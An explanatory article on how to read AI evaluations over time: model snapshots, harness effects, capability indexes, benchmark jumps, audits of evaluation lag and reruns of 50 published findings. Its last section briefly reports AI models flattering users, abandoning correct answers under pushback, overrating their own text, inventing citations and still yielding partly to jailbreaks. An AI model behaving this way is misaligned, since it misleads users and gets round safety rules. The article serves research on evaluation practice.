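# How to Analyse AI Systems That Keep Improving: Capability Forecasts and the Short Life of Single-Generation Evaluations

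## Model generations, capability growth and two opposite mistakes

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and other data, then follows instructions to write text or code or operate other software. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest models and release replacements every few months. In an evaluation, researchers test what a model can do by giving it a set of tasks, scoring the results and publishing the share it completed. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so researchers can give different models the same test.

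Evaluations are slow compared with the pace at which AI models change. A study can take a year to design, run and publish, and people go on citing it for longer, usually as a finding about "AI" rather than about the models it tested. Other analysts instead assume that models will keep improving, and draw conclusions about jobs, security or law from that assumption. Anyone who writes or judges either kind of analysis has to know exactly what was tested and which claims rest on expectation rather than measurement.

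### What a score describes

A model generation is a set of models that companies release around the same time and later replace with more capable successors. Version numbers are only a rough guide to generations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes Fable 5 as the start of the company's fifth generation. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 keep the same leading number, but 5.2 completed more than twice as many projects as 5.1 on one of the benchmarks described below. The frontier means the most capable models publicly available at a given date.

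A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists "gpt-5-2025-08-07", whose date identifies the version tested. A product name such as ChatGPT doesn't identify a snapshot, because the company can change the underlying model. One product can also use several models on the same day. For most applications, when Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it; flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. A researcher who tested "Fable 5.2" on biology without checking which model answered could publish results for Opus 5.

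A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and steps to follow. Elicitation is everything testers do to get a model's best performance, including writing prompts, choosing reasoning settings, providing tools and allowing repeated attempts.

The harness, the software that runs a model through a test, can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must discover by playing. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on it, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning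 and summarised older messages instead of deleting them, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The effect was still there a generation later. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. In the standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum, though, oddly, it was 35.2% with reasoning switched off. In the other harness, the model scored at least 96.7% at every setting. ARC Prize now reports both scores, which seems right because they measure different things: how a model performs with the same minimal interface as every other company's model, and how it performs with the features its developer built for it.

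Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large jump between generations but smaller than the one people were quoting. "AI scores 62.7%" is therefore incomplete, because the score is for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort in ARC Prize's standard harness.

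### Where the gains come from

Developers have four main ways of making models better:

- Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training. With more of it, a developer can train a larger model on more examples, and the model's predictions become more accurate.
- Better algorithms and data let a developer get more capability out of the same amount of calculation.
- In reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks, an automatic check or a judge scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.
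- More computation at answer time lets a finished model reason for longer, try several approaches and check its work before it replies.

The causes of progress change over the years. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* attributes a speed-up that began in 2024 to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step and make good use of extra computation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits research on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) and reinforcement learning. More recently, AI itself has become part of the explanation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic's internal research and found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's conclusion that most of the acceleration came from AI helping with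 the research, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

One source of capability growth can stall while the others continue, so evidence of a limit on training data, for example, does not by itself show that capability will level off. Extra computation at answer time and better harnesses also improve results after training has ended, so a published score can go out of date even if nobody releases a new model.

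### Two scales for comparing generations

Most benchmarks are informative only for a while. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. Since 2024, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores have almost no room left to rise. MMLU is now saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them.

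A capability index gets around saturation by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this by giving each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above that difficulty would score about 88%, and a model one unit below it about 12%. A computer then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test become comparable, as long as other models and tests link them.

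The resulting number has no natural unit (GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65), and it rests on the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues say is not true. The research group Epoch AI uses the method, with rescaled numbers, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but Jaeho Lee points out in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that on software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable scores 167. The software engineering scores are the ones to use when deciding which model can maintain a codebase.

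The other scale is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually half the time. Testers first record how long human experts need for each task. They then fit a curve of the model's success against that length, and read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose the fitted curve for some model runs like this (the figures are invented):

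| Time a skilled human needs | Model's success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

This model's time horizon is four hours, but it is only one hour at a success rate of 80%, so a horizon means little without its success rate. The four hours refer to how long the tasks take a human, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

Measured horizons have wide margins of error once models solve most of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The scale also depends on longer tasks being harder for the model, which is true for software but not everywhere. On the freelance projects described next, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that success rates were no lower on projects that take humans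 longer, so the Center did not report a horizon.

### How far two benchmarks moved in about a year

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. An agent is a model in a harness that carries out a whole task by itself. Each project comes with the brief, the input files and a professional's finished work, and half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%.

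By mid-2026 the top score was 4.17%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In early July, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that Claude Fable 5 had scored 16.1%; the Center for AI Safety gives 15.8%. In November Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

Some of the July jump came from elicitation. The testers gave agents up to 24 hours per project, professional software and a second agent that criticised the work until the first one had fixed it. The spending limit rose from $30 per task to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also had the stronger set-up and reached only 6.3% and 8.3%, so the set-up cannot explain the whole jump. Anthropic's November table supports this, with Fable 5.1 at 17.9%, Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

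Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose even further. It is a set of research-level mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, some of which would take an expert weeks. The best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 88% for Fable 5. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that it also solved the last problem that no model had solved.

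The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that in June 2026 the group corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 41 private ones for scoring, so 97.6% is 40 out of 41. In November 2025, Epoch AI had also raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The corrections cannot explain the rise, though. Even if the best model of July 2025 had solved all 12 faulty problems and received no credit for any of them, its corrected score would have been about 14 out of 41, or 34%.

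A more serious worry is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. But GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 problems that OpenAI had not seen and only 5 of the 28 that it had, and Fable 5, which reached 88%, comes from a competitor.

### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to treat the tested generation's limits as permanent and conclude that "AI cannot do X." *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*, an article for managers about the Remote Labor Index, appeared in the trade magazine Human Resources Director on 17 June 2026. It reported that even the most advanced agents succeed less than 5% of the time, which was correct for the leaderboard that day. It also quoted Udari Madhushani Sehwag, one of the benchmark's researchers, who advised basing decisions on proof rather than projections. She added, "I wouldn't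 expect to see a rapid jump," but the top score nearly quadrupled within three weeks.

Sehwag's practical advice, to use agents as assistants and have a person review the work, was sensible for the agents of the time. But the inference from "still under 5% after six months" to "no rapid jump" failed. That inference is itself a forecast, and people who refuse to forecast usually make one implicitly by assuming that nothing will change.

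Academic studies can also be overtaken by newer models. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford study that found AI often gave wrong health advice. The participants had used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but OpenAI had since moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. The study can't show whether the newer model would give the same people better advice.

The opposite mistake is to treat expected growth as already established, as in "AI will soon do X, so we must do Y." When METR published its first time-horizon paper in 2025, many readers took the rising line as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. An employer who closes a department because of that chart has made at least two assumptions that METR did not test: that the line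 will continue, and that success on METR's tasks carries over to the department's work.

The second assumption is easy to miss. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that METR chose software tasks that a computer can score and that involve no other agents, unlike much office work. Fox defends the broader reading by noting that METR has since found similar exponential patterns in mathematics, science and computer use. But a model can score highly and still fail to produce acceptable finished work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it expects of its employees. The employer may still be right about the next five years, but the decision wrongly treats a forecast as a measurement.

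An analyst who has just corrected one of these mistakes risks making the other. Someone who dismissed AI at 2.5% and then saw 41.3% learns that negative results expire quickly, and can easily go on to ignore all of them and count on the next doubling before it happens. Someone who planned around a capability that came late learns to trust only what testers have shown, which is always what past models could do. Both lessons are true, but neither is enough to work out how much capability to assume for the date the decision takes effect.

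It helps to keep the measurement and the assumption in separate sentences. The June finding remains accurate when stated as "in June 2026 the best agent on the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Cowork harness, completed 4.17% of the projects to a client's standard." A manager planning the next year's staffing also needs to consider what happens if the rate stays under 5%, if it climbs steadily, or if it passes 40% by the winter. In June the third possibility would probably have looked the most far-fetched. Each "if" states a growth path, meaning one explicit assumption about how a capability changes over time.

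## Checking which models an evaluation tested and how far behind they were

The June result for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Cowork harness is easy to interpret because the model, harness and month are known. Many published studies leave out at least one of these. To judge whether a finding still applies, an analyst first needs to learn from the paper which model the researchers tested, which snapshot they used, when they ran the test and with what settings. The analyst can then work out the evaluation lag, which is how far the tested models were behind the frontier, in time or in capability.

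### Finding the snapshot and the date

A careful author will give a model identifier such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" in the methods section or an appendix, but papers often omit it. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) checked 40 recent studies by hand and found a dated snapshot, or something equally precise, in only seven. Most of the others gave a family name such as GPT-4o or a product name such as Copilot.

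An evaluation should give the test date even when it names an exact snapshot, because a company can change how it runs a model without changing the model's name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked four language models to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, Facchini could retest only one of them under the same identifier. It still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but their advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Providers had retired two of the other models and withdrawn the third from the access route used for the audit.

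If a paper doesn't report a setting, it may be impossible to work it out later by running the model again, because models quickly become unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) lists fifteen models named in its own study, and ten of them were no longer available by 17 August 2026.

The date also shows where the delay came from. Iacono's collection includes *DiaGuide-LLM*, which Skjervold and colleagues published in November 2025 on health guidance for diabetes patients, and a study Xiao and Wang published in September 2025 on whether models can predict people's social decisions. On the day of publication, the newest model in *DiaGuide-LLM* was 479 days old, and the newest in Xiao and Wang's study was 477 days old.

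Skjervold and colleagues tested their model snapshot about a month after its release, and their paper appeared 14 months after that. Xiao and Wang ran their GPT-4o check when the model was 14 months old and published it seven weeks later. Faster publication would have made Skjervold and colleagues' results much more current, but it would have made little difference to Xiao and Wang's.

Readers can judge the researchers' choice of model by comparing the model with those available on the test date, but to decide whether to rely on the finding, they need to compare it with what people are using now.

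A model's age is only a rough guide to how far behind it is, because a ten-month-old model may be close to the frontier or several generations behind, depending on how much has come out since. A capability index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures this distance better, provided it includes a score for the tested model.

### An older model, a cheaper sibling and unreported settings

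Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, divide the problem into three parts and recommend keeping them separate.

- **Temporal lag** is the time between the release of the tested model and the release of the frontier model available on the test date.
- **Tier lag** means that the researchers used a weaker model when the same family already had a stronger one of about the same age. The two releases have to fall within 90 days of each other. GPT-4o mini, for example, came out about two months after the stronger GPT-4o.
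- **Configuration underspecification** means that the paper leaves out settings that affect the result, such as the prompts, the tools or whether the model's reasoning mode was on.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Temporal lag may be unavoidable when a study takes two years to publish. Tier lag already exists on the day of the test, often perhaps because the smaller model costs less. When the settings are missing, a reader can't tell how hard the researchers tried to get the best performance from the model.

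Papers very often leave out the settings a model was tested with. Gringras and Salahshoor had the full text of 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, and only 21.2% of those papers reported whether it was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had access to any. Just 36 of 3,052 papers gave every setting that applied.

Several small handicaps can combine into a large one. If nine choices each preserve 95% of a model's performance, 63% is left, and if each preserves 90%, 39% is left. Gringras and Salahshoor apply this reasoning to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and get from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps.

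That 9.9% is an illustration, not a measurement. Only three of the steps use scores measured on the benchmark, and each of those swaps in an older model. The other six are estimates, and the multiplication assumes that no step affects another. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 experiment is better evidence that settings matter, because it kept the same model and changed only the harness.

### From one test to a headline about "AI"

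Gringras and Salahshoor show how the three parts combine by describing an imaginary 2026 paper built from features they found in the literature.

Suppose researchers test GPT-4o mini on clinical diagnosis in January 2026. They give it no worked examples, reasoning mode, tools or web search, and it does badly. GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024 and GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so the researchers used a model about 17 months older than one they could have chosen. GPT-4o mini was also weaker than GPT-4o, so even in the summer of 2024 it wouldn't have represented the best that its own family could do.

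The researchers then write the paper, leaving the model version and the harness out of the methods section and concluding in the abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis." That weekend a newspaper runs the story as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis." A doctor who reads the abstract and the headline decides that language models can't diagnose patients, and regulators and policy writers soon cite the paper for the same point.

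This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The test result is real, the journalist has paraphrased the abstract fairly, and the doctor has drawn a reasonable conclusion from what was on the page. The missing detail is that the evaluation tested GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search. This omission seems to do the most harm in the abstract, since a reader who gets as far as the methods section can at least see which model family was tested.

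Axios describes a study, led by a researcher at Brown University, which found that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. The models tested included GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest of the Claude 3 models, so the study based its conclusion about "AI" partly on an old model and a small, cheaper one.

### How far behind the published literature is

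Three audits from 2026 measure how common this is. Two were mentioned above, and the third, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026), covers medical papers. The three audits' headline numbers can't be compared directly because each audit measures a different gap.

| Audit | Papers with a measured lag | What it measures | Result |
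| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 12,668 from several fields | ECI points between the best model tested and the frontier on the test date | Median of 10.45 points |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775 from medicine | Time from a model family's latest release to the paper's publication | Mean of 6.08 quarters in spring 2026 |
| Iacono | 40, picked by hand | Days from the newest tested model's release to the paper's publication | Median of 281 days |

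Gringras and Salahshoor started with 112,303 records from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, published between January 2022 and April 2026. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to select papers whose titles and abstracts showed that they tested a named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law and programming. That left 18,574 papers, of which 12,668 had a usable date and a model with an ECI score. Where a paper tested several models, they counted only the most capable one, which makes the gap look smaller.

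The median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap equals roughly ten months of progress. About one in six papers tested the frontier model.

The gap also widened by 4.07 points a year. Researchers moved to newer models, but more slowly than companies released them. In papers from the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model was still GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024.

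Optimistic findings about AI are about as likely to be out of date as pessimistic ones. Gringras and Salahshoor compared papers with positive and negative conclusions and found no clear difference.

They also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts generalise to "AI" or language models as a whole, with a margin of error from 47.3% to 57.9%. DeepSeek labelled all the abstracts, and the researchers corrected for its errors using 231 papers that two people had labelled by hand. The odds of such a claim rose by about 23% with each year of publication. An important weakness of this count is that a general conclusion based on many current models counts the same as one based on GPT-4o mini alone, so some of the 52.5% may be justified.

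The figure for tier lag is less reliable. Among 4,014 papers, the median distance to the stronger sibling was 12.63 points, but the calculation only includes papers where a stronger sibling existed, so the median could not have been zero. Of those papers, 2,588 compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, which most people would call different generations. They count as siblings because their dates in the audit's data are exactly 90 days apart. With OpenAI's release date for GPT-4, they are 91 days apart and no longer qualify, and the median falls to 8.54.

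### Why the gap shrinks when papers state their test date

The 10.45 figure depends on test dates that Gringras and Salahshoor mostly had to guess. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full give a test date. For the rest, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of 10.45.

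Wrong guesses about dates could explain much of this. Suppose researchers ran a test in January 2025 and published it in January 2026. Under the 180-day rule, the test is dated to July 2025, and their model is compared with competitors that didn't exist when they ran the test. If the frontier rises by 12.5 points a year, this six-month error adds about six points to the gap. When Gringras and Salahshoor tried several assumed delays on the whole sample, the median gap was 14.84 points with no delay and 3.83 points with a 365-day delay.

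The 746 papers aren't a random sample, so the closeness of 3.83 to 3.52 doesn't establish that the real delay is about a year or that the true gap is under four points. The papers come from the quarter of the collection that was available in full text. Half the papers in that quarter are medical, compared with 28% of the rest, and it also has more papers from 2023 and 2024 and fewer from 2026.

The median gap varied widely by year, at 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. A sample with extra papers from 2024 and few from 2026 will tend to show a smaller gap, although extra papers from 2023 would raise it. Authors who record their test date may also choose models more carefully, but that is a guess. To separate the two explanations, one could apply the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers and see how much their median changes.

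Model names raise a similar problem. In 2,659 papers, at least one model is identified only as "ChatGPT", with no version. Gringras and Salahshoor treat this as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023 by default. If they assume instead that each paper used the best model ChatGPT offered at the time, the overall median falls to 2.21 points. That assumption is probably too generous, since many people used the free version. But the default looks too harsh. The full text of 189 of these papers names the actual model, and the default had put it too far behind in 119 cases and never too far ahead.

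The median gap stayed above zero under all of these assumptions and on two other capability scales, so it's safe to say that the typical study tested a model behind the frontier. The size of the gap is much less certain, somewhere between 2 and 15 points, and anyone who quotes 10.45 should also mention the 180-day assumption.

### Slow publication or old models

The obvious explanation for the lag is that research takes time. Iacono's numbers seem to support it: the newest model was a median of 395 days old in the 25 journal articles and 56 days old in the 14 preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. (The last of the 40 was a company report.)

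But some individual papers are exceptions. In three preprints that appeared on 15 July 2026, the newest models tested were between 455 and 722 days old. One journal article appeared three days after its acceptance, but its newest model was already about 287 days old. Colbran and colleagues studied students' views of a chatbot built on GPT-4o and used the newer GPT-5 only to polish the language of their paper.

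Iacono chose the 40 papers for variety and was the only coder, and every paper included an OpenAI model. The medians therefore describe these papers and can't be generalized to the whole field. But the collection is small enough that a reader can check every entry.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues studied the same question with far more data. They searched for model names in the titles and abstracts of 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, covering January 2023 to June 2026. Between the first and last quarters of that period, the mean lag grew from 1.33 quarters (about four months) to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months).

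Some of that growth would have happened even if researchers had changed nothing. If everyone had tested GPT-3.5 in 2023 and gone on testing it, the lag would have grown by one quarter every quarter, because OpenAI had stopped releasing new versions. To allow for this, Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each model family had kept its 2023 share of the research. The mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. In this fixed-composition case it grows by 0.753 quarters per quarter, while the real figure was 0.329. The share of the drift that researchers avoided by moving to newer models is therefore

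1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 56%.

To keep the lag constant, they would have had to avoid all of it.

Doctors generally put the most trust in randomised trials, which compare groups assigned by chance. After adjusting for publication date, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that these trials tested models 4.62 quarters older than those in the comparison group of other studies. A calculation based on averages gave a smaller difference of 1.57 quarters, which could be due to chance. They argue that trials lag because of which models researchers choose, not because trials take longer. Of the trials that named a model, 62% used a family with no new release since the start of 2024, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families that were still getting new releases, trials were no further behind than other studies.

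If that is right, it's good news, because choosing a newer model is much easier than speeding up a trial. But the method can't really separate the two explanations. When a paper names only a model family, Bin Tareaf and colleagues assume that it used the family's latest version at the time of publication. They would therefore record a "GPT-4" trial that tested the original model in early 2023 and was published in spring 2025 as a test of GPT-4.1, with a lag of zero quarters instead of nine. This hides slow research in the group where they found no difference. That group also has only 22 trials, 11 of which named GPT-4.

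The other half of the argument has a related problem. A team that started a trial with GPT-3.5 in 2023, when it was a normal choice, and published in 2025 is counted in the 62%, even though the cause was the length of the trial. A team that wrote only "ChatGPT" is also included, because the search counts that as GPT-3.5. Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that with so few trials they can't rule out some effect of timing. Only the test dates could settle this, as with Skjervold and colleagues and Xiao and Wang, but half of the trials that named a model didn't even specify a version.

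The growth in the lag may be somewhat exaggerated too. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compiled the release dates by hand, and their table stops at the end of 2025. A paper from spring 2026 therefore shows a lag of at least two quarters even if it tested a model released that month. The table also lists the Chinese model family Kimi as discontinued since 2023, although its developer announced Kimi K3 in July 2026.

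Release dates are easy to get wrong. Axios gives 2024 for Llama 4, but the model came out in the second quarter of 2025, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues correctly report. Anyone calculating a lag should take the dates from the developers' announcements.

### Whether a newer model would change the result

No audit of this kind can show that a finding is wrong. As Gringras and Salahshoor write, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They measured how old and how capable the tested models were, but did not rerun any of the 18,574 studies. A newer model might succeed where the old one failed, or it might make the same mistakes. Readers can't tell which from the ECI, because a study may test something the index's benchmarks don't cover, such as reading heart traces or treating job applicants fairly.

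When Facchini's investment test was rerun on the providers' replacement models, they still favoured founders from elite universities, but by different amounts. In one case, the preference had moved from the size of the investment to the decision to invest at all. Nobody could have predicted these changes from the age of the old models.

Researchers who test the best model available have a gap of zero on Gringras and Salahshoor's scale, but they may still badly underestimate what the model can do if they switch off its reasoning and give it no tools.

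For the imaginary diagnosis paper, then, the lag is a good reason to reject the headline, but it doesn't support the opposite headline.

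## Judging which findings will outlast a model generation

Evaluation lag is a reason to doubt an old result, but only a rerun on newer models can show whether the result has changed. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) reran 50 widely cited findings about language models. By the end of September 2026, 22 of the findings had largely disappeared, 17 had become clearly weaker, 8 had held up, and 3 had grown stronger. Readers of an old study will mostly want to know which kinds of finding disappeared, because that gives them some basis for guessing about claims that nobody has rerun.

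### How the reruns worked

Queen and Zou repeated each finding's original set-up on 20 models, both small and large, from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a summary of an article in *Nature*, dates the 50 findings to between late 2022 and late 2025.

One finding might be a share of invented citations and another a drop in accuracy, so Queen and Zou put them all on a single scale, the relative effect size:

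e = effect in newer models / effect in the original paper.

An e of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the paper, and an e of 0 means it has disappeared. For each finding, they fitted a trend line of e against the models' release dates and took the line's value on 30 September 2026. They classed the finding as expired if that value was 0.2 or less.

For example, a 2023 study found that ChatGPT invented 55% of its citations. This finding expires once the trend line falls to a fifth of that rate, or 11%. An expired finding no longer describes newer models well, but developers may not have solved the problem. A model that invents one citation in nine is still too unreliable to work as a research assistant.

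| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in other number bases, missing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing citations, dropping a correct answer when the user objects |
| Weakened | 17 | Failing to infer "B is A" after learning "A is B" (the reversal curse), inventing names of software packages, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety rules) |
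| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | Rating their own text too highly, matching praise to the user's preferences, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

The table suggests that mistakes disappear in later models while preferences persist, but the breakdown by topic supports this only weakly. Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, nearly the same share as the six of eleven about deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Three of the ten findings about models as judges and reviewers persisted or strengthened, only slightly more than the rate of 11 out of 50 for the whole collection.

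Expired findings lasted about 16 months on average after publication, according to UA.News. The finding that models overcomplicate simple mathematics problems had the shortest life, about a month and a half. The finding that models describe Black women as resilient disproportionately often held for more than three years. The average leaves out the 28 findings that haven't expired, so the typical life of a finding must be longer than 16 months, though nobody yet knows by how much. The subtitle of *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a newsletter post named after the study, gives "a few months after publication", which is too short.

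### Invented citations in models and in journals

The 55% figure comes from Walters and Wilder, who had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews on various topics and checked whether each cited source existed. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) also gives their figure for GPT-4, which was 18%. The rate of nonexistent sources therefore fell by two thirds from one model generation to the next within a single study.

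GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation when Queen and Zou sent them the same prompts, but some other models still did.

In response to the reruns, Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, cautioned that fabricated references in scientific papers have nonetheless increased since 2023, UA.News reports. He said this is probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

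Topaz led an audit of 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four large databases. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that they found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference, according to Fortune (2026). In the first seven weeks of 2026, one in 277 did.

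Other audits also find that invented citations are increasing, but their counts differ. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone, based on four collections of papers. That is 36 times what Topaz's team found in three years, from a similar number of references. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln* describes a third audit, of half a million papers, which found a rising rate and more than 1,100 suspected fakes.

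The reruns and the audits measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The number of fake references in print depends on how often authors get references from a model, how often that model invents them and how often nobody checks. If a tenth of AI-suggested references came from a model that invents half of its references, 5% of the total would be fake even if every other model invented none. Checking also misses some fakes. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz said an AI app added a fake citation to one of his own papers while he was using it to polish the text. The citation got through several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it.

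Biomedical papers take roughly 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so the last papers in Topaz's audit date from 2025, before GPT-6.1 Sol or Sonnet 5.5 existed. The audit can't show whether these models will bring the rate down. It also can't prove that language models caused the whole rise, since Topaz's team doesn't rule out changes in how databases index articles or more activity by paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent papers.

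### How far to trust the counts

People tend to cite striking results, which are more likely than dull ones to owe something to luck or an unusual set-up. Such results tend to shrink in a rerun even if the models haven't changed. Some findings were probably also weak from the start. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* re-examines seven of its own claims and assumptions, and only one remains strongly supported. None of the failures required new data to find. Queen and Zou ran reproduction checks, but their panel starts in July 2024, well after the oldest findings appeared.

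The totals also depend on the age of the findings chosen. A claim from 2023 has had three years to expire and a claim from late 2025 has had less than one, so a collection with more recent papers would probably have shown fewer expired claims. With only 50 findings, the true share of expired ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 58%, even if these were a random sample of all findings about language models.

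Developers may also fix some failures because they are famous. Counting the r's in "strawberry" became a joke about AI, and any company could have trained its model on that question. If this explains the results, less famous versions of the same mistakes should persist, and there is some sign that they do. The finding that models invent citations expired, but the findings about invented package names and hallucinations (confident false statements) in specialised subjects only weakened. The Decoder also describes an experiment with 350 short questions in which models tended not to answer when asked about things that didn't exist. They hallucinated far more about real but obscure things, such as rarely cited research papers.

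But fame can't fully explain which failures disappear. Jailbreaks are as famous as any failure on the list and developers badly want to stop them, yet they still work to some extent. Models stopped failing at arithmetic in other number bases even though hardly any customer needs it, and general improvement seems a better explanation for that than targeted training.

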